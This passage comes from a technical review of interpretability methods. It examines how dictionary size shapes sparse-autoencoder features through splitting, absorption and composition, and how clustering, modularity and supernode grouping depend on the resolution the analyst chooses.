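The largest SAE has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and less than half the error, but it uses only a few more latents on each token. Those latents come from a much larger set, so each one can be more specific.

Latents differ from bins in two ways. First, a token falls into one bin but activates dozens of latents. Second, analysts can make narrower bins by splitting the old ones, but they train a larger SAE from scratch, so its latents need not be subdivisions of the smaller SAE's latents. Changing the dictionary size therefore mixes a scale effect with a zoning effect.

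### Splitting and composition

Leask and colleagues recount an example of feature splitting from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, which represents binary data as ordinary text characters, while a larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split, with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Splits like these do little harm, because a researcher who looks at the latents can easily see that they belong together.

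An SAE can split a feature that has no parts, so the network itself may not distinguish the three kinds of base64. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, even though the clouds had no inner structure for the extra latents to capture.

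Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. With nine latents, the SAE can have one for every combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

The sparsity penalty favours the merged latent. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, so that a blue square has the activation $u + v$. Two separate latents each need a value of 1, so the penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor $\lambda$). A merged latent must also have a direction of length 1, which is $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. It needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ to produce $u+v$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the merged one has the lower total loss, even if colour and shape are unrelated.

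The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how far it can merge features into combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and each shape has its own, but 100 if each colour-shape combination does. A researcher looking for a "blue" latent may therefore find it in a small SAE but not in a large one.

### Absorption

When one feature implies another, merging them takes no extra latents. For example, every token for the word "short" starts with S. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short". If both latents fire on "short", the penalty is again 2. But if the "short" latent switches to the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, the "starts with S" latent doesn't have to fire on that word, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Nothing changes for other words, because "short" never occurs without its S. Chanin and colleagues call this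 feature absorption.

They reproduced it with artificial data. A parent feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a child feature in 5%. When the two were independent, a small SAE recovered both of them. When the child appeared only together with the parent, the parent's latent stopped firing on those inputs. The average penalty shows why. It is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$ with separate latents and about 0.27 with absorption. (Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the directions have any length. The cost of a "short" token then falls from 2 to 1, and the average to 0.25.)

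The "short" example comes from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero (ablation), the model lost much of its preference for S as the word's first letter. Ablating the latent had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE represented in the "short"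 latent instead of the main one.

To find out how common this is, they trained probes, small classifiers that read the first letter from the activations. They counted an absorption whenever the probe identified the letter, none of the latents for that letter was active, and ablation showed that one other latent was the main source of the information. They tested SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection. According to Shi and colleagues, mean absorption rates reached about 35%. Rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token.

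These rates cover only spelling and depend on several cut-offs that Chanin and colleagues chose by inspecting the data. They are probably too low, since the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. Weak firing is common in the artificial data. When the child appeared with the parent only 95% of the time, the parent's latent still fired on inputs containing both, but its value fell from 1.00 to 0.67. An auditor using that latent as a detector with a cut-off of 0.8 would miss all of those inputs.

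The number of latents active per token also affects an SAE's resolution. SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With many active latents, they tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often. The cleanest latents appeared at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best setting varied by letter, and none of the SAEs matched the probes.

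### Hedging

When a dictionary is too small, two features that tend to occur together may have only one latent between them. The SAE can then lower its reconstruction error by pointing that latent partly towards each feature. Shi and colleagues describe this behaviour, known as hedging, and trace it to the error term of the loss rather than the sparsity penalty.

For example, suppose $u$ appears alone in 20% of inputs and together with $v$ in another 5%, and the SAE has a single latent. Ignoring the penalty and the constant vector, the direction with the lowest error lies about 13 degrees away from $u$, towards $v$. The SAE therefore adds about $0.22v$ to its reconstruction of every input that contains only $u$. If $v$ had appeared in the same 5% of inputs but always alone, the best direction would have been $u$ itself.

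Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks and absorption gets worse as it grows, so changing the size reduces one distortion but increases the other. Shi and colleagues add that a latent that merges two correlated features describes the network correctly if the network itself stores them along one direction.

### When splitting and absorption are optimal

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that even a perfectly trained dictionary would have these effects. Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal solution must meet, assuming the loss above, directions of length 1 and no restrictions on the encoder. Two latents with different directions fail this condition if one fires only when the other does, as "labrador" would with "dog".

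Dorrell identifies two ways a dictionary can avoid using both a "dog" latent and a breed latent for the same dog. In splitting, it has a latent for each breed and no "dog" latent. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent. The latents become mutually exclusive in both cases, so absorption is a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

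Splitting also has no natural stopping point. If a token activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that token's activation would reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty. The calculation for the blue square applies to any such pair. Given enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for each data point, although points in the same direction from the constant vector $b$ can share a latent. Real SAEs are far from this limit. The largest one in Leask and colleagues' experiments had about 3,000 training tokens for every latent.

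Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 14 million pairs of latents, none violated it on the kind of web text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that stood for islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation in code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an SAE to be optimal. The failures show that an SAE fits the text it was trained on, and that its labels may not carry over to other text.

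A parent can also replace its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption as well, although it is nearly the reverse of what happens with "short". Their penalty charges $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its value. Suppose $k$ children are present at once, each consisting of a shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Using $k$ child latents costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using one parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

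$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.28 for ten. With one child the parent never wins, so the theory does not contradict the example of "short", because a token is only one word. Top-k SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 conditions. Evidence from real SAEs is more indirect. Families of related words in Pythia-160m, a small research model, followed the predicted order, but on a measure that the researchers developed after finding that their preregistered one depended mainly on family size.

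More latents do not always help to separate a child concept from its parent, even when researchers can combine them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask whether some group of latents fires together on exactly that set. With a ReLU encoder, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the child's examples lie at 1 and 3 on a line, and another example of the parent lies at 2. Any latent that fires at both 1 and 3 also fires at 2, so adding more latents cannot exclude the example at 2.

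### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE finds new information or only redescribes what a smaller one already captures. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added missing information, and they call it novel. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller SAE already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

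Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the comparison relied on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. When the SAEs had 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents (43%) were novel. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

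Leask and colleagues could not just add the reconstruction latents, so they swapped them in groups, removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE at the same time. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. By adding and swapping, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Some of the latents they swapped in resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which composition would produce but simple splitting would not.

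As a control, they compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Retraining at the same size therefore changes the dictionary much less than doubling its size does. Individual latents can still be unreliable. Shi and colleagues report that, in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that reappeared across training runs carried most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

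The threshold of 0.7 is itself a choice about aggregation, because it splits a continuous range of similarities into two groups. Leask and colleagues chose it by looking at which latents raised or lowered the error in GPT-2, and the same procedure gave 0.4 for Gemma 2. A latent that combines equal parts of two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent at the 0.7 threshold. One that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 and counts as novel, although it contains no new feature. With a threshold of 0.4, combinations of up to six would count as reconstruction latents. The share of novel latents is therefore less certain than the finding that some exist, which is based on the measured fall in error.

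### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain combined features, it should be possible to break those features down. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

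The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To test whether the breakdowns made sense, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest ordinary counterpart and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

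This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE can be split into smaller parts, but it does not show that the meta-latents are the smallest possible units. Almost half the variance remains unexplained, and a meta-SAE of a different size would probably give different parts. Shi and colleagues also note that the method is based only on the directions and does not test whether the network uses the parts separately.

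### Comparing networks through different dictionaries

Researchers often compare networks by the share of their SAE latents that pass some test. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, count a latent as "semantic" if the output tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, 25.6% of latents passed in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

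Differences between the SAEs alone could produce a gap like this. Suppose an SAE has 100 latents and 40 of them pass. If a larger SAE for the same network splits each passing latent into three that also pass, the share that passes rises from 40% to 67% (120 of 180). If it instead splits each failing latent into three that also fail, the share drops to 18% (40 of 220). A fair comparison needs SAEs of similar size and sparsity, or several sizes for each network.

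The figures also depend on the pass mark, which Liu and Deng set for each model at the median of one chosen layer. A looser mark, at the 25th percentile, gives 50.5% for Gemma and 33.4% for Llama, a gap of 17 percentage points. A stricter mark, at the 75th, gives 10.0% and 6.9%, a gap of 3 points. But for both models, the order of the layers hardly changed anywhere between those two percentiles. In Gemma the share is high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end, while in Llama it climbs from near zero.

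### Whether there is a right size

A larger SAE finds features that a smaller one misses, but composition and absorption also change the features the smaller one had already found, so the list of features keeps changing as the SAE grows. This counts against the hope, shared by many researchers, that SAEs would reveal the canonical units of a network, which Leask and colleagues define as a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might find the "true features". The novel latents support this view, as does a finding by Templeton (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. But if a larger dictionary only added missing features, the features that were already clear would stay the same.

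Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and that researchers should try several and choose the one that suits the task. Their tests fit this advice. When they used the single best latent to classify texts in eight datasets, accuracy varied with dictionary size differently for each dataset. When they tried to remove one concept while leaving others intact, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every step. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEs for models of board games, larger dictionaries were better at recovering the known state of the board, but measures that did not use the known state showed no difference between sizes. Leask and colleagues' approach requires a task with a measurable result. A researcher exploring a network without such a task has no basis for choosing a size, and could settle on the one that gives the most appealing features.

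A more sceptical position is that the finest latents describe the data rather than the model. Dorrell's limit of one latent per data point supports this, as does the dictionary of 1,000 latents for two clouds. But latents often affect what the network does. Liu and Deng removed one semantic latent at a time and measured the change in the score of the output token most closely tied to it. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.1 or less for other latents of similar strength. This shows that the directions matter to the network, but not that they have the right granularity. If a network uses "blue" and "square" separately, removing a "blue square" latent will still change its output.

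The sceptical position is therefore right about the limit, but the evidence does not show how close today's dictionaries are to it. The second position has the most support for practical work. A claim that a network "has a feature" for something should state the dictionary size at which the feature appeared, and a missing latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

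The standard loss makes it unstable for a parent feature and its child to coexist, so some researchers have changed the loss to try to keep coarse and fine features in the same dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange the latents in a fixed order and require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Suppose the first part contains a latent for "starts with S" but not one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent did not activate on the word "short", the first part alone would reconstruct that word's activation badly, so the loss penalizes absorption.

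*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent in the lower levels to a parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, and each level must reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it. During training, the method also moves inactive children to parents that need more.

Cao and colleagues compared Matryoshka and tree SAEs with an ordinary top-k SAE on GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents each. Both had less splitting and absorption than the ordinary SAE at every sparsity level tested, and much less composition. The tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than the other two. Its advantage over the Matryoshka SAE on splitting, absorption and composition was clearest with about 6,000 latents and mostly disappeared at 49,000. A third design, matching pursuit, reconstructed activations best of the four, but had more splitting and absorption than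 the ordinary SAE.

Cao and colleagues also found that a common rule for identifying parent and child latents is unreliable. Under this rule, one latent is the parent of another if the first is active whenever the second is. A latent for times of day and weekdays therefore counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly on those words. Another latent, which fired on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, counted as the parent of most others. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. The tree SAE had far more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs, which is partly to be expected because its training encourages such pairs.

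Tree SAEs have more latents that never fire, and some of their pairs still fail the second condition. Both designs also require the analyst to make choices about resolution, such as the number of levels (two or four in these experiments) and the number of latents in each. More fundamentally, Shi and colleagues object that the nested design imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the finished dictionary does not show that the network uses it. The same objection applies to tree SAEs.

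## Grouping neurons, activations and latents into clusters

Researchers use clustering to look for modules among neurons, recurring states among activations and shared concepts among latents. A clustering method always returns clusters. The analyst either chooses the number of clusters directly or influences it through another setting, such as a maximum distance between the members of a cluster or a resolution parameter that favours smaller or larger groups.

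### Clusters in data that have none

The most common method, k-means, requires choosing the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres among the data, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between points and their centres, but no step checks whether the points form separate groups.

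Suppose the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method then cuts the line into $k$ equal pieces. Points spread evenly over a length $w$ have a variance of $w^2/12$, so $1/k^2$ of the variance remains inside the clusters. The clusters therefore "explain" $1 - 1/k^2$ of the variance, which is 75% for two clusters, 89% for three and 99% for ten, even though the data have no gaps. This share always rises with $k$, so it cannot show which $k$ is right.

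Setting a maximum distance instead of $k$ doesn't solve the problem. In leader clustering, a point joins the nearest existing cluster if that cluster's first member is within the maximum distance, and otherwise starts a new cluster. On the same line, a maximum distance of 0.1 gives 5 to 10 clusters and a maximum of 0.01 gives 50 to 100, depending on the order in which the points arrive.

### Modules of neurons

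An early test of whether networks contain modules came from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated each network as a graph in which the neurons are nodes and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. They then used spectral clustering, which computes $k$ coordinates for each neuron from the pattern of links, so that strongly linked neurons tend to lie close together, and runs k-means on those coordinates. They scored the resulting clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by their normalised cut, or n-cut:

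$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X_i})$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the cluster's neurons, of the strengths of all their links. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's link strength that goes to other clusters, and a low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. Assigning neurons at random to $k$ clusters of equal size would give a score of about $k - 1$, so scores for different values of $k$ are not comparable.

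With $k = 12$, networks with random starting weights had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Filan and colleagues define a network with a lower n-cut as more clusterable in absolute terms. But a few very large weights can lower the n-cut without any meaningful arrangement, so they measured relative clusterability by comparing each network with 50 versions whose weights were shuffled within each layer. The table gives average scores for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero, and pruning removes the weakest 90% of connections.

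| Training | n-cut of trained networks | n-cut of their shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning only | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 penalty, no pruning | 9.06 | 6.50 |

All three kinds of network are more clusterable than untrained ones in absolute terms. But the networks trained with an L1 penalty are much less clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights, so their clusterability comes from the sizes of their weights rather than from how training arranged them.

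In the other two rows, every network beat all 50 of its shuffles. Networks that had memorised random images also beat all of theirs, but networks that had failed to learn such images did not, which suggests that the clusters come from learning. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the differences could be tiny. For example, ResNet-50 scored 4.125 against 4.185 for its shuffles. Most of the small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, did not beat their shuffles.

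Filan and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the number of clusters, $k$, by clustering 40 pruned networks at other values of $k$ and comparing each network with 320 shuffles. No network beat every shuffle with two clusters, but 37 did with four, 40 with seven and 39 with ten. The researchers conjecture that the result holds for any $k$ that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

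The layers probably explain the failure at $k = 2$. A layered network is easy to cut in two by separating the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling the weights within a layer doesn't change the total strength of its links, so this cut has the same score in a trained network and in its shuffled versions. If links were equally strong on average throughout these networks, separating the input and first hidden layer from the rest would score 0.34. The measured averages were between 0.31 and 0.33. An analyst who had tried only two clusters would have concluded that training creates no modules.

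Even at larger $k$, the result describes only how the weights are arranged, so a cluster of strongly linked neurons does not necessarily have a function of its own.

### The resolution limit of modularity

Another common score, modularity, needs no $k$. It compares the number of links inside each module with the number expected by chance, and the analyst keeps whichever partition scores highest. For a network with $L$ links,

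$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{l_c}{L} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $l_c$ is the number of links inside module $c$ and $d_c$ is the number of link ends at its nodes, so a link inside the module counts twice. Merging two modules joined by $l_{12}$ links changes the score by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{12}}{L} - \frac{d_1 d_2}{2L^2}$$

If a single link joins two modules, merging them raises the modularity score whenever $d_1 d_2 < 2L$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of link ends in each module and $L is the number of links in the network. Two modules with equal numbers of link ends therefore merge if each has fewer than $\sqrt{2L}$. A nearly isolated module has about twice as many link ends as internal links, so the merged module can have up to about $\sqrt{2L}$ internal links. Any reported module with fewer internal links than this may be two or more modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy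 described this resolution limit in 2007.

In a ring of five-node groups, every node is linked to the other four in its group, and a single link joins each pair of neighbouring groups. Each group has 10 internal links and 22 link ends. With 20 groups, the network has $L = 220$ links, and the groups stay separate because $22 \times 22 = 484$ exceeds $2L = 440$. With 30 groups, $2L$ rises to 660, and merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises modularity from 0.876 to 0.888. The groups are identical in both networks and merge in the second only because the rest of the network is larger.

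Many programs let the analyst multiply the second term of $Q$ by a resolution parameter $\gamma$. Merging then raises $Q$ only if $d_1 d_2 < 2L/\gamma$, so a larger $\gamma$ gives smaller modules. This moves the limit but does not remove it, and the analyst again has to choose a number. The limit can be large in practice. The pruned networks in the clusterability experiments had about 40,000 connections left. If each counted equally, maximizing modularity could merge distinct modules into one with up to about 280 internal links.

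### Regions of activations

Researchers can also group the activations themselves. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a version of leader clustering to divide a model's activations into regions. The method subtracts a fixed centre from each activation, scales the result to length 1 so that only its direction counts, and measures distances by angle. The analyst chooses a percentile $p$, which sets the maximum distance at the value that $p$% of sampled activation pairs fall below.

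The method then processes activations one batch at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar (the activation that started that region). If no exemplar is close enough, the activation becomes a new one. Exemplars never move. When Rumbelow used running averages as centres instead, the centres drifted towards the overall mean, and a few huge regions often absorbed most of the data. Construction ends when a full batch, normally 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

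The number of regions thus depends on both the data and $p$. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, lowering $p$ from 8 to 0.5 raised the number from 226 to 18,674. Resolution can also differ at the same $p$. With $p = 1$, that layer had 5,796 regions, while layer 12 of the base model had 20,295.

Rumbelow tested how well single regions detect 500 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which half the texts for each concept contain it. The analyst can represent a region by the average of its members or by its exemplar. A text's score is the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the region. For each concept, Rumbelow picked the region that best separated 144 labelled texts, then measured its AUROC on 72 others.

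| Percentile $p$ | Regions | AUROC with region average | AUROC with exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

The best resolution depends on the readout. Using 5,796 regions gives the highest AUROC with region averages but the lowest with exemplars. An analyst who stopped at $p = 1$ would conclude that finer regions make detection worse with exemplars and generally better with averages. The table comes from a single build at each resolution, so the exemplars' sharp improvement at the finest resolution may partly reflect which activations arrived first.

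The comparison with SAEs also depends on resolution and readout. Choosing the best of 16,384 SAE latents for each concept in the same way gives an AUROC of 0.911. Region averages beat this at four of the five resolutions, but exemplars beat it only at the finest, by 0.003. Rumbelow's headline result of 0.937 is slightly optimistic because it is the best of ten combinations of resolution and readout on the test texts.

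### Which regions reappear

Exemplars depend on the order of the data, so Rumbelow built five dictionaries from differently ordered data at each of three resolutions. For every two dictionaries, an algorithm paired the regions one to one so that the averages of paired regions were as similar as possible. A region's stability is its average cosine similarity to its partners in the other four dictionaries.

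Rumbelow also proposes a score that predicts stability from a single dictionary:

$$D_i = \log_{10}\left(|C_i|\, c_i^2\right)$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of activations in region $i$, and $c_i$ is the length of their average. Since every activation has length 1, $c_i$ is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region of 1,000 activations with $c_i = 0.5$ scores 2.4, and a region of 100 with $c_i = 0.9$ scores 1.9. The score is meant to be higher when a region's average is more reliable, which is when the region has many activations and they point in similar directions.

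The rank correlation between this score and stability was about 0.68 at every resolution. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 across builds, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth. Most of the score's predictive power comes from region size, since the number of members alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability. The score is useful for discarding doubtful regions, but even the highest-scoring fifth do not reappear exactly.

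### Two correct groupings of the same prompts

A small experiment shows how resolution can determine which property the regions represent. Rumbelow wrote 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. The colours were red, blue and yellow, which gives six ordered pairs. Rumbelow grouped the activations at the last token into regions and used the adjusted Rand index to compare these with the known colours. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

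A coarse setting produced three regions, which matched the final colour perfectly but had an index of only 0.57 when compared with the ordered pairs. At a finer setting with seven regions, the index rose to 0.99 for ordered pairs and fell to 0.56 for the final colour. With 29 regions, it was down to 0.46 for pairs and 0.21 for the final colour.

The three-region and seven-region groupings both describe something real in the activations, so neither is the single correct one. The 29-region grouping mostly splits prompts that have the same colours. Rumbelow could tell these cases apart only because the colours were known beforehand, and researchers exploring a model rarely have that kind of information.

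### What k-means reveals about sparse autoencoders

SAEs can reconstruct most of the variance in a model's activations. In an informal experiment, a researcher tested whether this is evidence that activations are sums of a few features. The researcher replaced each activation with its nearest k-means centre, and the centres explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones.

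A figure that high is easy to reach in one dimension, as in the example of evenly spread points, but hard in many. If activations formed a round, normally distributed cloud in $d$ dimensions, $k$ centres could explain at most $1 - k^{-2/d}$ of the variance in new data, which is about 5% for 512 dimensions and a million centres. Activations are therefore far from a round cloud. They may form genuine clusters, or they may vary continuously but mainly along a few directions, which would also let k-means explain much of the variance.

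K-means describes each activation by a single centre and adds nothing together, so a high share of explained variance is weak evidence that activations are sums of features. But it is not evidence against this, because such sums can also lie close to a limited number of centres. The researcher who ran the experiment drew no conclusion for or against SAEs. The figure also depends on the formula for explained variance. Someone who repeated the experiment got 60% with one formula and 72% with another.

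### Grouping latents into supernodes

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the latents or neurons that contributed, and the likely output tokens. Its links estimate how much each node contributed to later ones. The latents usually come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one graph for Gemma 2 2B has 1,182 latents even after researchers removed the least influential ones.

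To make a graph readable, researchers merge latents with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". Doing this by hand can take one or two hours for a single prompt. For the Dallas graph, a human annotator put 21 latents into five supernodes and left out the rest.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) replaced the annotator with fixed rules. They recorded each latent's response to a few related prompts and assigned it one of four roles, such as detecting a particular word or promoting a particular output. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode. The rules grouped 458 latents from the Dallas graph into eight supernodes.

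They then tested both groupings by intervention. Starting from a question about a city in another state, they suppressed the latents for that state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas or Austin, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with the human ones. When they instead amplified the most influential latents regardless of group, the model answered "Austin" for at most six states. (They allowed several strengths for each method, and also different combinations of groups for the two that used supernodes.) On average, they amplified about 97 latents at a time with the automatic supernodes and four with the human ones. Since both groupings worked about equally well, this test gives no reason to prefer the automatic grouping, with 458 latents, to the human one, with 21.

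Birardi and Paulo also checked whether their four roles matched natural clusters in the responses of about 8,000 latents. Three standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters gave 13, 8 and 10 rather than four. Moving any of the rules' main cut-offs by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of latents. The boundaries between roles are therefore fairly stable, but this does not show that four is the right number. Birardi and Paulo describe the roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

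*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral clustering instead, and applies it to neurons. Two neurons count as similar if the same input tokens activate them and they push the model towards the same outputs. The analyst still chooses $k$ by hand. The paper uses 64 clusters for questions about state capitals and 20 for prompts that led a model to give harmful medical advice.

One study compared clustering methods at $k = 16$ and $k = 64$ using three scores. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other one. The second score measures how unequal the clusters are in size, and the third counts pairs of neurons in the same cluster that have opposite effects on every output. The chosen method had a silhouette score of 0.07 at 16 clusters and 0.19 at 64, so its clusters were not sharply separated in either case.

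One rejected variant had higher silhouette scores than the chosen method, 0.09 with 16 clusters and 0.27 with 64, so silhouette alone would have favored it at both settings. But its clusters were far more unequal. Its share of opposing pairs was also higher, at 0.5% with 16 clusters and 5.2% with 64, compared with 0.1% and 0.0% for the chosen method. The objection that it mixes opposite effects is therefore much stronger with 64 clusters.

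### More latents in the same groups

A language model can also do the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each latent and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. The model first grouped the 50 most influential latents, then assigned the others in batches of 50, and finally merged or dropped groups. The table gives averages for 15 graphs that people had also annotated.

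| Grouping | Latents grouped | Supernodes | Latents per supernode | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% |
| Model, top 50 latents | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% |
| Model, top 100 latents | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83.1% |
| Model, top 200 latents | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 81.9% |
| Model, all latents | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% |

Including all latents instead of only the top 50 increased the number of grouped latents almost eightfold but added only about one supernode. The number of supernodes stayed stable partly because GPT-5 mini was instructed to put later latents into existing groups or leave them out, and to create new groups only rarely. The most influential latents may also already cover the main concepts.

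To calculate the detection score, Patel and colleagues gave a language model a description of a supernode and descriptions of ten latents, and asked which latent belonged to the supernode. Guessing would give 10%, and randomly formed supernodes scored 22.1%. The nine wrong options were latents that the grouping had left out. Once a method has grouped nearly everything relevant, the remaining latents are probably easier to rule out, which may account for part of the rise to 93.4%. Choosing the wrong options this way may also put the human annotators at a disadvantage, because they left out many related latents to keep their graphs simple. In a second test, the model had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a supernode's latents. Human and automatic groupings scored almost the same on this test, with 81.8% for the human groupings and 81.7% to 84.2% for the automatic ones.

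Groups can get a good detection score without being at a useful level of detail. Earlier research had found that language models can add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues grouped latents in graphs for about 200 addition problems and obtained 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most named particular digits or symbols, and others had vague labels such as "numeric context". The detection score on a sample of 20 graphs was 87%. The groups were coherent, but they did not separate the two paths.

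### Testing candidates at two resolutions

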